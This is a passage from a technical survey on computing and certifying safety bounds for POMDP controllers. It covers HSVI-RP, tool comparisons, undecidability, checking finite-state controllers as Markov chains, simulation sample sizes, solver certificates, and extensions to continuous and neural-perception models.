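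### HSVI-RP

Ho and colleagues designed a version of HSVI for undiscounted reachability probabilities, called HSVI-RP. It works as follows:

1. The solver starts with a lower bound from blind policies and an upper bound from full observability.
2. It makes trips from the starting belief and stores the beliefs it finds in a graph. If an action leads to a belief that is already there, the solver links to it instead of storing a second copy.
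3. At each belief, it considers the actions whose upper bounds are within ξ of the highest. It picks the one with the highest sum of upper bound and bonus, where the bonus is larger for actions it has rarely tried. It chooses readings in a similar way, and avoids those that lead back to a belief already visited on the same trip.
4. A trip ends at a depth limit, or when the gap is a small fraction of the gap at the start. In the experiments, the limit began at 200 steps and rose by 10 whenever the bounds stopped improving.
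5. The solver then backs up both bounds at the beliefs it visited.
6. After every ten trips, it recomputes the upper bounds of the whole graph together.

The last step lowers upper bounds that are stuck because of a loop. Beliefs at the edge of the graph, which the solver has not yet expanded, keep their proved upper bounds. The solver resets all other beliefs to their lower bounds, then repeats backups until the values stop rising. At the crossing, the starting belief resets to 0.97785. Looking raises its value to 0.98685, and waiting cannot raise it further, so the new upper bound is 0.98685 instead of 0.995.

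Ho and colleagues prove a soundness lemma, which states that the true value at every belief is between the two bounds after every iteration. The user can therefore stop the solver at any time. However, the proof assumes that the recomputation in the last step has fully converged. Because the recomputation starts from below, stopping it early can give an upper bound that is too low.

Suppose a belief leads back to itself with probability 0.999, and otherwise to an unexpanded belief with an upper bound of 1. The correct upper bound is 1, but an estimate that starts at 0 rises by only about 0.001 per round. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.001 would stop after two rounds and report about 0.002. A team can guard against this by running one more backup on the final numbers. If none of them rises, they are valid upper bounds, regardless of how the program computed them.

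The convergence theorem covers only the lower bound. It guarantees that the lower bound at the starting belief approaches the best achievable probability if the search considers every action (ξ = 1) and some optimal policy needs only finite memory. Ho and colleagues set ξ to 0.1 in their experiments, so the theorem does not apply to those runs, although the soundness lemma does.

The finite-memory condition can fail even in simple problems. If the delivery robot could look at the crossing any number of times without penalty, each look would make it a little more certain. Its probability of arriving on time would approach 0.995 but never reach it, so there would be no optimal policy. The lower bound would still get as close to 0.995 as the team wanted, because a longer search would find policies with more looks.

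Ho and colleagues leave the full analysis of the upper bound to future work. They note that the bound can be made to converge if the robot can reach only finitely many beliefs, but that in some problems the solver would have to explore infinitely many beliefs to lower it.

### Which side each tool bounds

Engineers can also use probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM. Four tools handle POMDPs in different ways:

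- **PRISM** replaces the continuous range of beliefs with a grid and computes both bounds.
- **Storm** expands beliefs outwards from the start and cuts off the exploration at some point. One method uses the value of a simple policy at the cut-offs and gives a lower bound. A separate method gives an upper bound.
- **PAYNT** searches directly for finite-state controllers, starting with those that have little memory. The value of the best one it finds is a lower bound.
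- **SAYNT** alternates between Storm and PAYNT and uses the results of each to improve the other. It also gives only a lower bound.

When the tool maximises the probability of success, a lower bound is enough to certify the controller that achieves it. The upper bound shows when further search is pointless or when no controller can meet the requirement. If the tool instead minimises the probability of a collision, the team needs an upper bound on the lowest achievable collision probability, and any controller the tool finds gives one.

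Ho and colleagues compared these tools with HSVI-RP, with a limit of two hours per problem:

| Problem | PRISM | Storm, upper bound | PAYNT | SAYNT | HSVI-RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4 × 4 | [0.21, 1.0] | ≤ 0.984 | ≥ 0.928 | ≥ 0.928 | [0.928, 0.928] |
| Grid, 20 × 20 | No result | ≤ 1.0 | ≥ 0.524 | ≥ 0.667 | [0.782, 0.783] |
| Refuel, 8 × 8 | No result | ≤ 0.509 | ≥ 0.445 | ≥ 0.445 | [0.445, 0.446] |
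| Drone, 4 × 4 | No result | ≤ 0.942 | ≥ 0.869 | ≥ 0.890 | [0.884, 0.957] |
| Refuel, 20 × 20 | No result | ≤ 0.999 | ≥ 0.018 | ≥ 0.204 | [0.328, 0.999] |

HSVI-RP did best on the grids. It solved the large one in 33 seconds. On the small one it expanded 194 beliefs, while Storm needed 10 million to reach the same lower bound. Having both a lower and an upper bound also saves time. On four of the problems, SAYNT found a nearly optimal controller in under seven minutes, but it kept running until the time limit because it had no upper bound to show that the controller was nearly optimal.

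HSVI-RP had not solved the drone problem after two hours, and SAYNT found a tighter lower bound and Storm a tighter upper bound. All these bounds apply to the same model, so a team can combine the tightest two and conclude that the true value is between 0.890 and 0.942. Ho and colleagues suspect that large end components make HSVI-RP's upper bounds uninformative here. They also note that their solver starts from blind policies, which usually have a lower bound of 0, and suggest starting it from a controller found by PAYNT instead.

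HSVI-RP clearly fails on the large Refuel problem, Refuel20. Its lower bound of 0.328 is the best of any tool, but its upper bound of 0.999 is almost the same as no bound. The best controller might succeed in anywhere from a third of missions to nearly all of them. If the requirement were a success probability of 0.95, the team could neither certify the controller it has nor show that the requirement is impossible. The comparison dates from 2024, and newer versions of the tools may do better.

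### What undecidability rules out

More computing time might close the gap on Refuel20, but no solver can close it on every model. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate the highest reachability probability in all POMDPs. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, explain that this holds even if an error of 1/3 is allowed. No algorithm can always distinguish models where the best probability is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3.

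The difficulty lies entirely in the upper bound. Under any policy, the probability of arriving within n steps rises towards the probability of ever arriving, so a solver that examines longer and longer plans can approach the best value from below as closely as the user wants. If some method also produced upper bounds that always converged to the best value, a program could run both until the bounds nearly met, which would contradict the theorem. So for any method of computing valid upper bounds, there are models on which the bounds stay well above the true value.

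The theorem still leaves a safety team with several options:

- A solver can compute valid bounds for any model, and on many models they do meet.
- If the mission has a fixed maximum length, an algorithm can compute the best probability exactly, although this may take too long in practice.
- A model checker can compute the success probability of a given finite-state controller in polynomial time.
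- An algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

Avoiding a hazard is also easier to analyse than reaching a goal. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of staying safe forever in every POMDP. The best probability of staying safe for n steps is an upper bound on this value and falls towards it as n grows.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* helps with the lower bounds by proving that if any policy stays safe with probability above some threshold, then a policy with finite memory does too. The proof first shows that a robot has probability zero of staying safe forever without reaching a belief from which it can guarantee safety. A policy that exceeds the threshold must therefore reach such a belief within some finite number of steps with probability above the threshold. After that, finite memory is enough to stay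 safe. A program can in principle list all finite-state controllers, check each one, and keep the best.

This is consistent with the fact that no algorithm can decide in general whether a controller that meets a given safety threshold exists, because approximating a number is different from comparing it with a threshold. If the best probability of staying safe is exactly 0.998 and the requirement is to exceed 0.998, the bounds can get closer to that value forever without showing whether the requirement can be met. A team that leaves a safety margin is less likely to run into this problem.

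A team can therefore, in principle, approximate the lowest achievable collision probability in any model. It can be sure of approximating the highest probability of arriving without a collision only if the mission has a time limit or the model belongs to a special class.

### Models where approximation is possible

Two recent papers identify such classes. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which, each time the robot enters a state, it has some chance of learning exactly which state it is in. A warehouse robot that sometimes reads a unique floor marker might be an example, if the markers reveal everything in the state. An algorithm can approximate reachability probabilities in these models in exponential time.

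Asadi and colleagues first find a number of steps after which the rest of the mission has little effect on the value. At every belief, at least one action preserves the best achievable value. A robot that picks among these actions at random will eventually learn that it has reached the target or can no longer do so, and they bound how long this takes. They can then treat the mission as having a fixed length and approximate its value with a point-based method. The result extends to requirements about what happens infinitely often, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station.

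The crossing is not a revealing model, because both readings are possible whether or not it is blocked, so the robot can never be certain. But it belongs to the class of posterior-deterministic models that Fijalkow and colleagues study. In these models, the current state, the action and the reading together determine the next state. The robot may never learn the true state, but if it does, it never loses track of it. The crossing qualifies as long as the robot can observe how its trip ended, because the crossing doesn't change during the visit. The rover and its rocks also qualify, because the rover moves reliably and the rocks don't change.

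A robot does not qualify if its wheels can slip without it noticing, because it can then lose track of its position. This excludes the 20-by-20 grid, where the robot can't always tell whether a move has failed. Glare that comes and goes unnoticed also excludes the crossing, which still qualifies if the glare lasts for the whole visit.

For posterior-deterministic models, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm whose lower and upper bounds always converge to the true value. The problem is therefore solvable for these models, but the algorithm is impractical because it runs in triply exponential time, and they don't know whether a much faster one exists. HSVI-RP solved the grid in 33 seconds even though the grid is outside this class, so a model's class is a poor guide to whether a solver will succeed on it.

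### Proposing with samples, checking without a discount

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* describes CPLUS, a method that uses no upper bounds. It uses a discounted planner to suggest actions but does not base the safety claim on that planner's value estimates.

The planner, DESPOT, simulates possible futures to choose an action after a given history. A learning algorithm generalises from these choices to build a finite-state controller. Storm then computes the controller's safety probability without discounting. If the probability is above the threshold, CPLUS returns the controller. Otherwise, Storm provides a set of runs that end in failure and whose combined probability breaks the requirement. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where the controller and the planner would choose different actions, adds that case to its data, and builds a new controller.

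Any controller that CPLUS returns meets the threshold in the model, however poor the planner's suggestions were. The method is guaranteed to return a controller only if the planner behaves like a finite-state controller that meets the requirement by some margin. Otherwise it may stop without finding one or run forever.

The results are mixed. In one test, a robot in a hallway had to move right 50 times and then down, with a required success probability of 0.99. CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory nodes in 139 seconds. PAYNT found none in ten minutes, because the number of possible controllers grows quickly with memory. Storm on its own found a policy in about a second.

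CPLUS did much worse on random grids with holes, where the robot had to stay safe forever without being able to tell one safe cell from another. With a required probability of 0.5, it solved all five 5-by-5 grids, two of the five 10-by-10 grids and none of the 20-by-20 grids. PAYNT solved four of the five largest grids in a hundredth of a second, using controllers with only one memory node. Storm's lower bound was 0 on all of them.

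Part of the reason may be DESPOT's discount factor of 0.95, which gave almost no weight to a fall many steps ahead. The paper acknowledges that longer missions may be more sensitive to this setting. Storm's check prevents such a planner from producing a false safety claim, but it can't improve the actions the planner chooses.

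## Checking the controller that will be deployed

A solver's bounds apply to the best policy for the model. The robot runs one particular controller, whose failure probability can be much higher, so the safety claim has to be about that controller.

### Which bound supports which claim

A lower bound on the best achievable success probability certifies only the policy that attains it, and an upper bound does not certify any controller. In the crossing example, the best probability of arriving on time is at most 0.995, but a robot that goes immediately arrives on time with probability 0.9.

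An upper bound can show that a requirement is impossible to meet. Suppose a customer demands on-time arrival at 98% of crossings. After HSVI's first trip the upper bound is 0.98685, so the requirement might still be achievable. After the second trip the bound is 0.97785, which proves that no controller with this sensor and two looks can comply. The team then needs a better sensor, a faster detour or a different requirement.

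The team can also compute an upper bound on the highest collision probability that any policy could cause. At the crossing this bound is 0.1, because the worst policy drives into every obstruction. If only one crossing in 1,000 were blocked, the bound would be 0.001, and even a badly faulty controller would stay within the limit of 0.002. Few real hazards are rare enough for this to work, but where it does, the safety claim remains valid after any change to the control software.

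### When the solver's policy achieves its lower bound

A robot that uses alpha-vectors usually picks the vector with the highest value at its current belief, takes the action stored with it, updates the belief and picks again. It may therefore switch between plans. To see why its value is still at least the lower bound, let V(b) be the highest value of any vector at b, and let α be the vector that has this value, with action a. The backup that produced α used a vector αₐₒ for each reading o, so

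V(b) = R(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · (αₐₒ · bₒ) ≤ R(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(bₒ)

where bₒ is the belief after reading o. The inequality holds because V(bₒ) is the maximum over all the vectors, including αₐₒ. Applying it n times gives

V(b₀) ≤ expected reward in the first n steps + γⁿ · E[V(bₙ)]

With γ below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, and what remains is the value of the policy.

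Bouton and colleagues treat the solver's bounds as guarantees on the resulting policy. For the lower bound, the argument supports them under these conditions:

- The solver's starting vectors satisfy the same inequality, as those of blind policies do.
- The solver has kept αₐₒ, or another vector at least as good at bₒ. SARSOP may have deleted one that the robot later needs.
- The robot computes its belief exactly and starts from b₀.
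- The last term vanishes. Without a discount, this requires a mission that is sure to end.

The last condition can fail at the crossing if the robot may wait without using up a look. "Wait, then look twice" has the same alpha-vector as "look twice", (0.982, 0.9405). A robot that breaks the tie in favour of waiting has the same belief afterwards, so it waits again. It never arrives, although the lower bound is 0.97785.

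The team can avoid this by storing, with each vector, the vectors that its backup used. After reading o, the robot moves to αₐₒ instead of choosing again. It therefore follows one fixed plan and no longer needs a belief. The plan's value is at least the vector's value, with or without a discount.

Following the stored plan also keeps the collision probability within its limit. Suppose the team selected the careful policy for the crossing with the 0.94 detour. If the robot instead switches after each reading to the plan with the best arrival probability, it will cross when the readings are mixed, which raises its collision probability from 0.001 to 0.019. The collision probability computed for a plan applies only if the robot follows that plan to the end.

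### Turning a controller into a Markov chain

A stored plan of this kind is a finite-state controller. It has a fixed number of memory nodes, each with an action and a rule for which node comes next after each reading. Many controllers that didn't come from a solver also fit this form. In a hand-written controller, each node is one combination of the values the program remembers, so a program with three yes-or-no flags and a counter from 0 to 9 has at most 80 nodes.

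Kraske and colleagues give the example of a rover that must decide whether a sandy corridor is passable. It can drive over grains that are large and smooth or small and angular, but not over the other two combinations. The controller measures size and then texture. It needs a separate node for each size, because a "smooth" reading suggests that the corridor is passable if the grains are large but impassable if they are small.

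Once the controller is fixed, the robot makes no more free choices. Each pair of a hidden state s and a node n leads to other pairs with known probabilities:

P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = P(s′ | s, a) · Σₒ P(o | s′, a)

Here a is the action at node n, and the sum covers the readings that take the controller from n to n′. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, called the product. Its failure probabilities solve a set of linear equations with one unknown for each pair. The calculation doesn't involve beliefs, and it gives the controller's value directly instead of two bounds on the best value.

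The two-look rule at the crossing has four nodes:

| Node | Action | After "clear" | After "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look | Node 2 | Node 4 |
| 2 | Look | Node 3 | Node 4 |
| 3 | Go | Run ends | Run ends |
| 4 | Detour | Run ends | Run ends |

With two hidden states there are eight pairs, but the robot can't collide at a clear crossing, so only four of them matter. Let v₁ to v₄ be the collision probabilities from each node at a blocked crossing:

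v₃ = 1 and v₄ = 0

v₂ = 0.1 · v₃ + 0.9 · v₄ = 0.1

v₁ = 0.1 · v₂ + 0.9 · v₄ = 0.01

One crossing in ten is blocked, so the collision probability is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, as before.

Suppose a programmer removes the limit on looks and sends the robot back to node 1 after a "blocked" reading, instead of to the detour. The robot then goes only after two "clear" readings in a row. The equations become v₁ = 0.1 · v₂ + 0.9 · v₁ and v₂ = 0.1 + 0.9 · v₁, and their only solution is v₁ = v₂ = 1. At a blocked crossing, the robot keeps looking until the sensor misses the obstruction twice in a row, then drives into it. The overall collision probability is 0.1, fifty times the limit. The double miss takes 110 looks on average, so a simulation that stopped every run after 50 looks would show a collision at only 36% of blocked crossings.

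When a controller fails the check, a model checker can also show how it fails. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* gives an example on a small grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and the robot sees only the colour of its cell. The robot must stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. The first candidate controller keeps moving right. The model checker returns the run in which four moves succeed and the robot leaves the grid, which has probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The final controller, which has four nodes, moves the robot right three times and then back and forth between two safe cells. This keeps the robot safe with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

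### Controllers extracted from neural networks

A recurrent neural network has a memory, a list of continuous numbers that it updates after each reading. Because this memory can take infinitely many values, the product isn't a finite chain. Researchers therefore fit a finite-state controller to the network's behaviour and check that controller instead. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) did this in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* by restricting the memory to a finite set of values. The monograph *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the approach as four steps: train the network, extract a controller, evaluate it, and improve it.

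Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to much larger models. They trained networks in simulation, recorded the readings and actions, and extracted controllers in two ways. One uses Alergia, an algorithm that merges histories after which the network behaves alike. The other trains a second network whose memory has a set number of nodes. The model checker Storm then computed the value of each controller. The table gives average success probabilities on three problems, with the model-based tool SAYNT for comparison:

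| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Controller from Alergia | Controller from second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The controllers from the second network had only three nodes. Training and extraction took about half an hour, the same amount of time SAYNT was given. Hudák and colleagues also tried HSVI-RP, but its implementation couldn't handle their large reachability models. On a smaller problem with 11,000 states, SAYNT clearly beat the extracted controllers.

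Storm's result for a controller extracted from a recurrent network is as valid as its result for any other finite-state controller. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* objects that such extraction gives no formal guarantees, which is true of the extraction itself, since it only imitates the network on sampled runs. The team has to deploy the extracted controller, because Storm's result does not apply to the network.

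The loss in extraction can matter more for safety than for the task. On Intercept it is only 0.01, but that is five times the collision limit at the crossing. The network's score of 1.00 doesn't show that it is safer, because the score comes from only about 512 simulated runs. Even if every run had succeeded, the failure probability could be as high as 0.006 at 95% confidence.

Extraction loses more performance when one controller has to work in many possible models. In an avoidance problem with 7,056 variants, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. The second network matched the original when Hudák and colleagues let it keep a continuous memory, so the small number of nodes caused the gap. More nodes might help, but they make the chain larger and the check slower.

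### How many simulated runs a claim needs

Simulation is the obvious alternative to a calculation, and it works for any controller. The difficulty is the number of runs. If n independent runs are all free of collisions, the Clopper–Pearson formula for the 95% upper limit p reduces to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

About 3,000 collision-free runs therefore support an upper limit of 0.001. But the two-look rule, whose true collision probability is 0.001, would complete 3,000 runs without a collision only 5% of the time. 1,500 collision-free runs are enough to show that the rule meets the limit of 0.002, but it would achieve this only 22% of the time. The team would do better to plan a longer test that allows some collisions. In 10,000 runs, the team should expect about ten collisions, and up to twelve would still give an upper limit below 0.002. The two-look rule would pass this test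 about four times in five.

Estimating the rate p itself takes far more runs. With n runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for a 95% interval within 10% of p on either side, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.1p. If p = 0.001, n is about 380,000. As Kraske and colleagues note, the error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For a finite-state controller, solving the linear equations gives the exact value without any runs.

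Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for this with weights. Each run is weighted by its probability in the real model divided by its probability in the altered one. At the crossing, the team could raise both the probability of an obstruction and the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.5. One run in eight then ends in a collision, and each collision has a weight of 0.2³ = 0.008, so the average is still 0.125 × 0.008 = 0.001. About 2,700 runs give the precision that previously took 380,000. The method depends on knowing how failures happen. If the robot can also collide because its brakes fail, and the altered simulation leaves brake failures as rare as they were, a few thousand runs may contain none. The estimate would then be too low even though it looked precise.

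### How the machine departs from the analysis

The calculation applies to the controller as written down, but the program on the robot can differ from it even if the sensor matches its model exactly.

**Approximate belief filters.** Many robots represent the belief by a set of random samples, especially if they plan during operation. After one "clear" reading, the crossing is blocked with probability 0.0137. A filter that draws 100 samples from this belief has a 25% chance of drawing no "blocked" sample. It then assigns an obstruction zero probability, and no later "blocked" reading can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the reading. A finite-state controller avoids this problem because it doesn't compute a belief.

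**Time-outs.** Suppose that 5% of looks return no reading in time, and that the software treats a missing reading as "clear". The effective miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and the collision probability is 0.0021, which is over the limit. If the software treats a missing reading as "blocked", the collision probability is 0.0009. The team should add "no reading" to the list of observations and give every node a rule for it. It should do the same for any reading to which the model assigns zero probability because, as Kraske and colleagues note, designers tend to specify actions only for the readings they expect. A planner that runs during operation can also run out of time and return a worse action.

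Each software change to the rule creates a new controller with its own failure probability, as the programmer's change to the crossing rule showed. The check is usually fast enough to run automatically before every release.

### Certificates for the solver's arithmetic

The tools that compute these probabilities can be wrong too. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) lists several known faults. The most common algorithm stops when its estimates barely change, which can be far too early, as in the HSVI-RP example. One published replacement has an omission in its pseudocode that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. Rounding errors can also change a tool's answer from "no" to "yes". With a safety margin of 0.001, rounding alone will rarely matter, but stopping too early easily could.

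One remedy is a certificate, which lets someone else check the result without trusting the program that produced it. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed certificates for models with visible states, which include the Markov chain of a fixed controller. For an upper bound on the probability of failure, the certificate is a list x with one number between 0 and 1 for each state. It is valid if x is 1 at every failure state and, at every other state,

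x(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) · x(s′)

This is the same test as the extra backup that guards against stopping HSVI-RP too early. If no number rises, all of them are valid upper bounds. This is because a backup of x gives at most x, so repeated backups starting from 0 can never pass x as they rise to the true probabilities.

For the two-look rule at a blocked crossing, a team could submit 0.011 for node 1, 0.11 for node 2, 1 for node 3 and 0 for node 4. The check confirms that 0.11 ≥ 0.1 × 1 and 0.011 ≥ 0.1 × 0.11. The collision probability is therefore at most 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.0011. The submitted values are slightly too high, but the bound still holds. If the solver had reported 0.09 for node 2, the check would fail because 0.09 is less than 0.1 × 1.

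Reversing the inequality is not enough to prove a lower bound on success, because a value of 1 satisfies the reversed inequality even at a state where the robot waits forever. Chatterjee and colleagues add a second list, which gives each state an upper bound on the number of steps to the goal along some possible path. The waiting state has no path to the goal, so its entry is infinite and its certified success probability must be 0.

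The researchers used Storm to generate certificates for 447 benchmark problems and obtained valid ones for 396. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic produced many invalid certificates, directed rounding (which rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down) produced fewer, and exact fractions produced none. Generating a certificate typically took up to four times as long as an ordinary run. The researchers also wrote a separate checker, proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for machine-checked proofs, that usually checks models with a million states within 30 seconds. Checking certificates also exposed bugs in their own additions to Storm.

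*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certificates to multiple requirements, including requirements about the order of events. This would suit a team with separate limits on collisions and late arrivals. Kohlen and colleagues instead prove the solver itself correct, including its low-level code and directed rounding. They report that it is competitive with standard tools.

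These checks do not cover the model itself. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the step that builds the chain from the engineer's description, and checking a certificate cannot reveal a wrong number in that description. If someone types a miss rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the two-look rule still gets a valid certificate for a collision probability of 0.00001.

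## Continuous motion, neural perception and planning during operation

HSVI and SARSOP need a finite list of states and enough time to plan before the robot sets off. Real robots have continuous positions and speeds, many use neural networks for perception, and some meet too many situations to plan for in advance. Researchers have extended the bounds to all of these cases, but the extended bounds are often weaker. Some may fall on either side of the true value, some hold only with a certain probability, and some apply only to very small networks.

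### Staying safe when the state is continuous

A stochastic hybrid system has continuous quantities, such as a temperature, and discrete modes, such as a heater being on or off, and both can change at random. In *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lesser and Oishi (2014) apply point-based planning to such systems with noisy sensors. They look for the highest probability of staying in a safe set K for N steps, or a lower bound on it.

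Their planner replaces the belief with an information state σ. For each state s, σ(s) is the probability density of being at s now and having been in K at every earlier step. After action u and reading y, the update is

σ′(s′) = P(y | s′) · ∫ₖ p(s′ | s, u) σ(s) ds / P(y | σ, u)

This is Bayes' rule with an integral in place of the sum, except that the integral covers only K, which permanently removes any probability outside K. The total of σ is the probability, given the readings, that the system was safe up to the previous step, so it can be less than 1.

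Alpha-vectors become alpha-functions, where α(s) is the probability that a fixed plan keeps the system safe from state s onwards. The plan's value is the integral of α(s)σ(s) over s. The best value is again a maximum over plans, so the earlier argument for the lower bound also applies to sampled information states.

If every possible information state is within a distance δ of a sampled one, the loss from sampling is at most N · δ for a mission of N steps. With five steps and a δ of 0.01, the bound is 0.05. This is far tighter than the PBVI bound because a fixed mission length removes the factors of 1/(1 − γ). Sampling densely enough to guarantee such a δ is still hard.

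A computer can't store arbitrary functions, so Lesser and Oishi also divide the readings and the states into cells. Rounding the readings keeps the lower bound valid, because a robot with exact readings can do at least as well by rounding them and following the same plan. Rounding the states, however, can make the computed probability too high, because it changes the physics. Every temperature in a cell now behaves like the cell's representative point, so one that is about to leave the safe range may behave like one further inside.

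Lesser and Oishi prove that this error is at most

N · M · c · δ

where M is the number of modes, δ is now the cell width, and c depends on the noise. For a single quantity that changes slowly apart from random movement, their formula gives c ≈ 0.88 · (1/w + 1/v) when the cells are small, where w and v are the standard deviations of the sensor noise and the random movement. A more accurate sensor therefore needs a finer grid, because the probability of a given reading changes faster across each cell.

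### A heated room

Lesser and Oishi's example is a room that must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for five steps. At 18.7 °C, the room loses about 0.2 degrees per step with the heater off and gains about 0.6 with it on, and random noise is added to each change. The thermometer is noisy, and the heater doesn't always respond to a command. The starting temperature is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one degree. Even if its mean is in the middle of the range, the room starts outside it with probability 0.024, so no controller can keep the room in range throughout with probability above 0.976.

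The computation used 40 sampled information states per step. It took the following times:

| Temperature cells | Readings rounded to 1° | To 0.5° | To 0.1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° wide | 51 s | 205 s | 27 min |
| 0.01° wide | 2.5 hours | 4.3 hours | 30 hours |

All versions produced nearly the same controller, which turns the heater off at the start if the mean temperature is above about 18.7 degrees. The coarse grid was therefore good enough for choosing a controller, but its safety estimate is less reliable. The estimated safety probabilities fell when the cells became finer, and Lesser and Oishi acknowledge that gridding the state can make the estimate too high.

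Subtracting the proved gridding error from the estimate would restore a valid lower bound, but the error formula is very loose. If the sensor noise and the random movement both have a standard deviation of one degree, the formula gives 1.8 for the coarse grid and 0.18 for the fine one. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 80,000 cells for each heater setting. The results changed little between the two grids, which suggests but doesn't prove that the real error is probably much smaller. A team could use the coarse grid to find the controller and then simulate that controller with continuous temperatures, which gives a statistical bound without gridding error.

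Lesser and Oishi also tried representing the information state and the alpha-functions as sums of bell curves instead of using a grid. The approximation ripples at the sharp edges of the safe range, so an alpha-function can exceed 1 or be positive outside the range. This method took between 6 and 93 minutes and gave lower estimates than the grid method. Lesser and Oishi expected both methods to work only for systems with a few modes and at most two or three continuous dimensions.

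### A classifier inside the model

A fixed grid divides the state space without regard to the structure of the problem. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) instead divide it along boundaries that come from the robot's own neural network. Under certain conditions, this division causes no error.

In this model, the robot's exact position determines the perception network's output, whereas a confusion matrix replaces the network with random errors. The robot is uncertain about its position because many positions give the same output. If the network makes an error at one position, looking again from there always repeats it. The model must also include every quantity that affects the output.

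One test problem is a car looking for a parking space in a square area. The network takes the car's coordinates and assigns them to one of 16 grid cells. It has a single hidden layer of 14 ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the boundaries between its classes consist of straight line segments. An existing algorithm works backwards through the layers to find the exact regions where the output is constant, which for this network are 62 polygons.

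The solver, NS-HSVI, stores each alpha-function as a list of polygons with one value each. To back up a polygon for a given action, it does the following:

1. Move the polygon to where the action would take it.
2. Cut the moved polygon wherever the network's output changes or the value of the following plan changes.
3. Move the pieces back to where they came from.
4. If the action has several random outcomes, repeat this for each one and overlay all the cuts, together with any boundaries where the reward changes.

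All positions within a final piece have the same reward, lead to the same outputs and reach the same later values. One number therefore represents the whole piece exactly, and the lower bound holds at every position in it, including those the solver never sampled.

The upper bound is harder to extend. In a finite model, mixtures of stored beliefs and the certain states cover every belief, but with infinitely many states no finite list can. Yan and colleagues therefore use the best available mixture and add a penalty for the mismatch:

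V(b) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ + ½ (U − L) · ∫ |b(s) − Σᵢ λᵢ bᵢ(s)| ds

Here yᵢ is the proved upper bound at stored belief bᵢ, the weights λᵢ sum to 1, and U and L are the highest and lowest possible values. If b does not overlap any stored belief, the integral is 2 and the penalty is the whole range U − L, so the bound is uninformative. The upper bound is useful mainly at beliefs that overlap those the search has visited.

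Yan and colleagues prove that NS-HSVI stops with the bounds as close as the user wants, provided the discount factor is below 1. They represent a belief either as a few exact points or as a uniform distribution over a region. Some of their results:

| Problem | Hidden neurons | Starting belief | Regions in the lower bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 4 × 4 | 14 | 3 points | 80,494 | 33 s |
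| Parking, 8 × 8, four obstacles | 15 | 3 points | 1,410,799 | 30 min |
| Parking, 8 × 8, four obstacles | 15 | 1 region | 550,685 | 35 min |
| Aircraft, 3 actions | 9 networks of 16 | 4 points | 154,009 | 4 min |
| Aircraft, 3 actions | 9 networks of 16 | 1 region | 22,919 | 17 min |

On the larger parking problem with three starting points, the lower and upper bounds were 343.5969 and 343.5974. A robot is unlikely to start at exactly one of three points, so Yan and colleagues also shifted the starting points slightly and rechecked the lower bound. The bound computed from a region was at least as high in every case. In a similar test, they listed every position the car could reach from its starting points in a few moves and gave this finite model to SARSOP. SARSOP was faster, but for small shifts its lower bound was never better than the one from NS-HSVI, which updates the whole polygon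 around each point it visits.

In the aircraft problem, another aircraft is climbing towards the robot's own, and nine networks advise whether to climb or descend. The penalty is 1,000 if the two are within 100 feet of the same altitude when they lose horizontal separation. From the four starting points, the expected discounted total is between −1.23 and 0. Even values this close to zero don't rule out a near-collision, because the discount factor of 0.75 sharply reduces later penalties. If the encounter began 20 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the discounted penalty might be only 1,000 × 0.75¹⁹ = 4.2. The bound would then allow a near-collision probability of up to 0.29. The flight paths that Yan and colleagues plotted avoid the danger zone, which is better evidence than the discounted bound, but only for those starting points. They leave undiscounted values to later work.

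### Why large vision models are out of reach

To use this method, the team must know every weight in the network, and the network must be piecewise linear or have a usable piecewise linear approximation. The robot's movements must have a finite number of possible outcomes, which rules out the bell-shaped noise in the heated room. The movements must also turn polygons into polygons. According to Yan and colleagues, this rules out a related system for horizontal collision avoidance, because the aircraft's motion would distort the regions so that they were no longer polygons.

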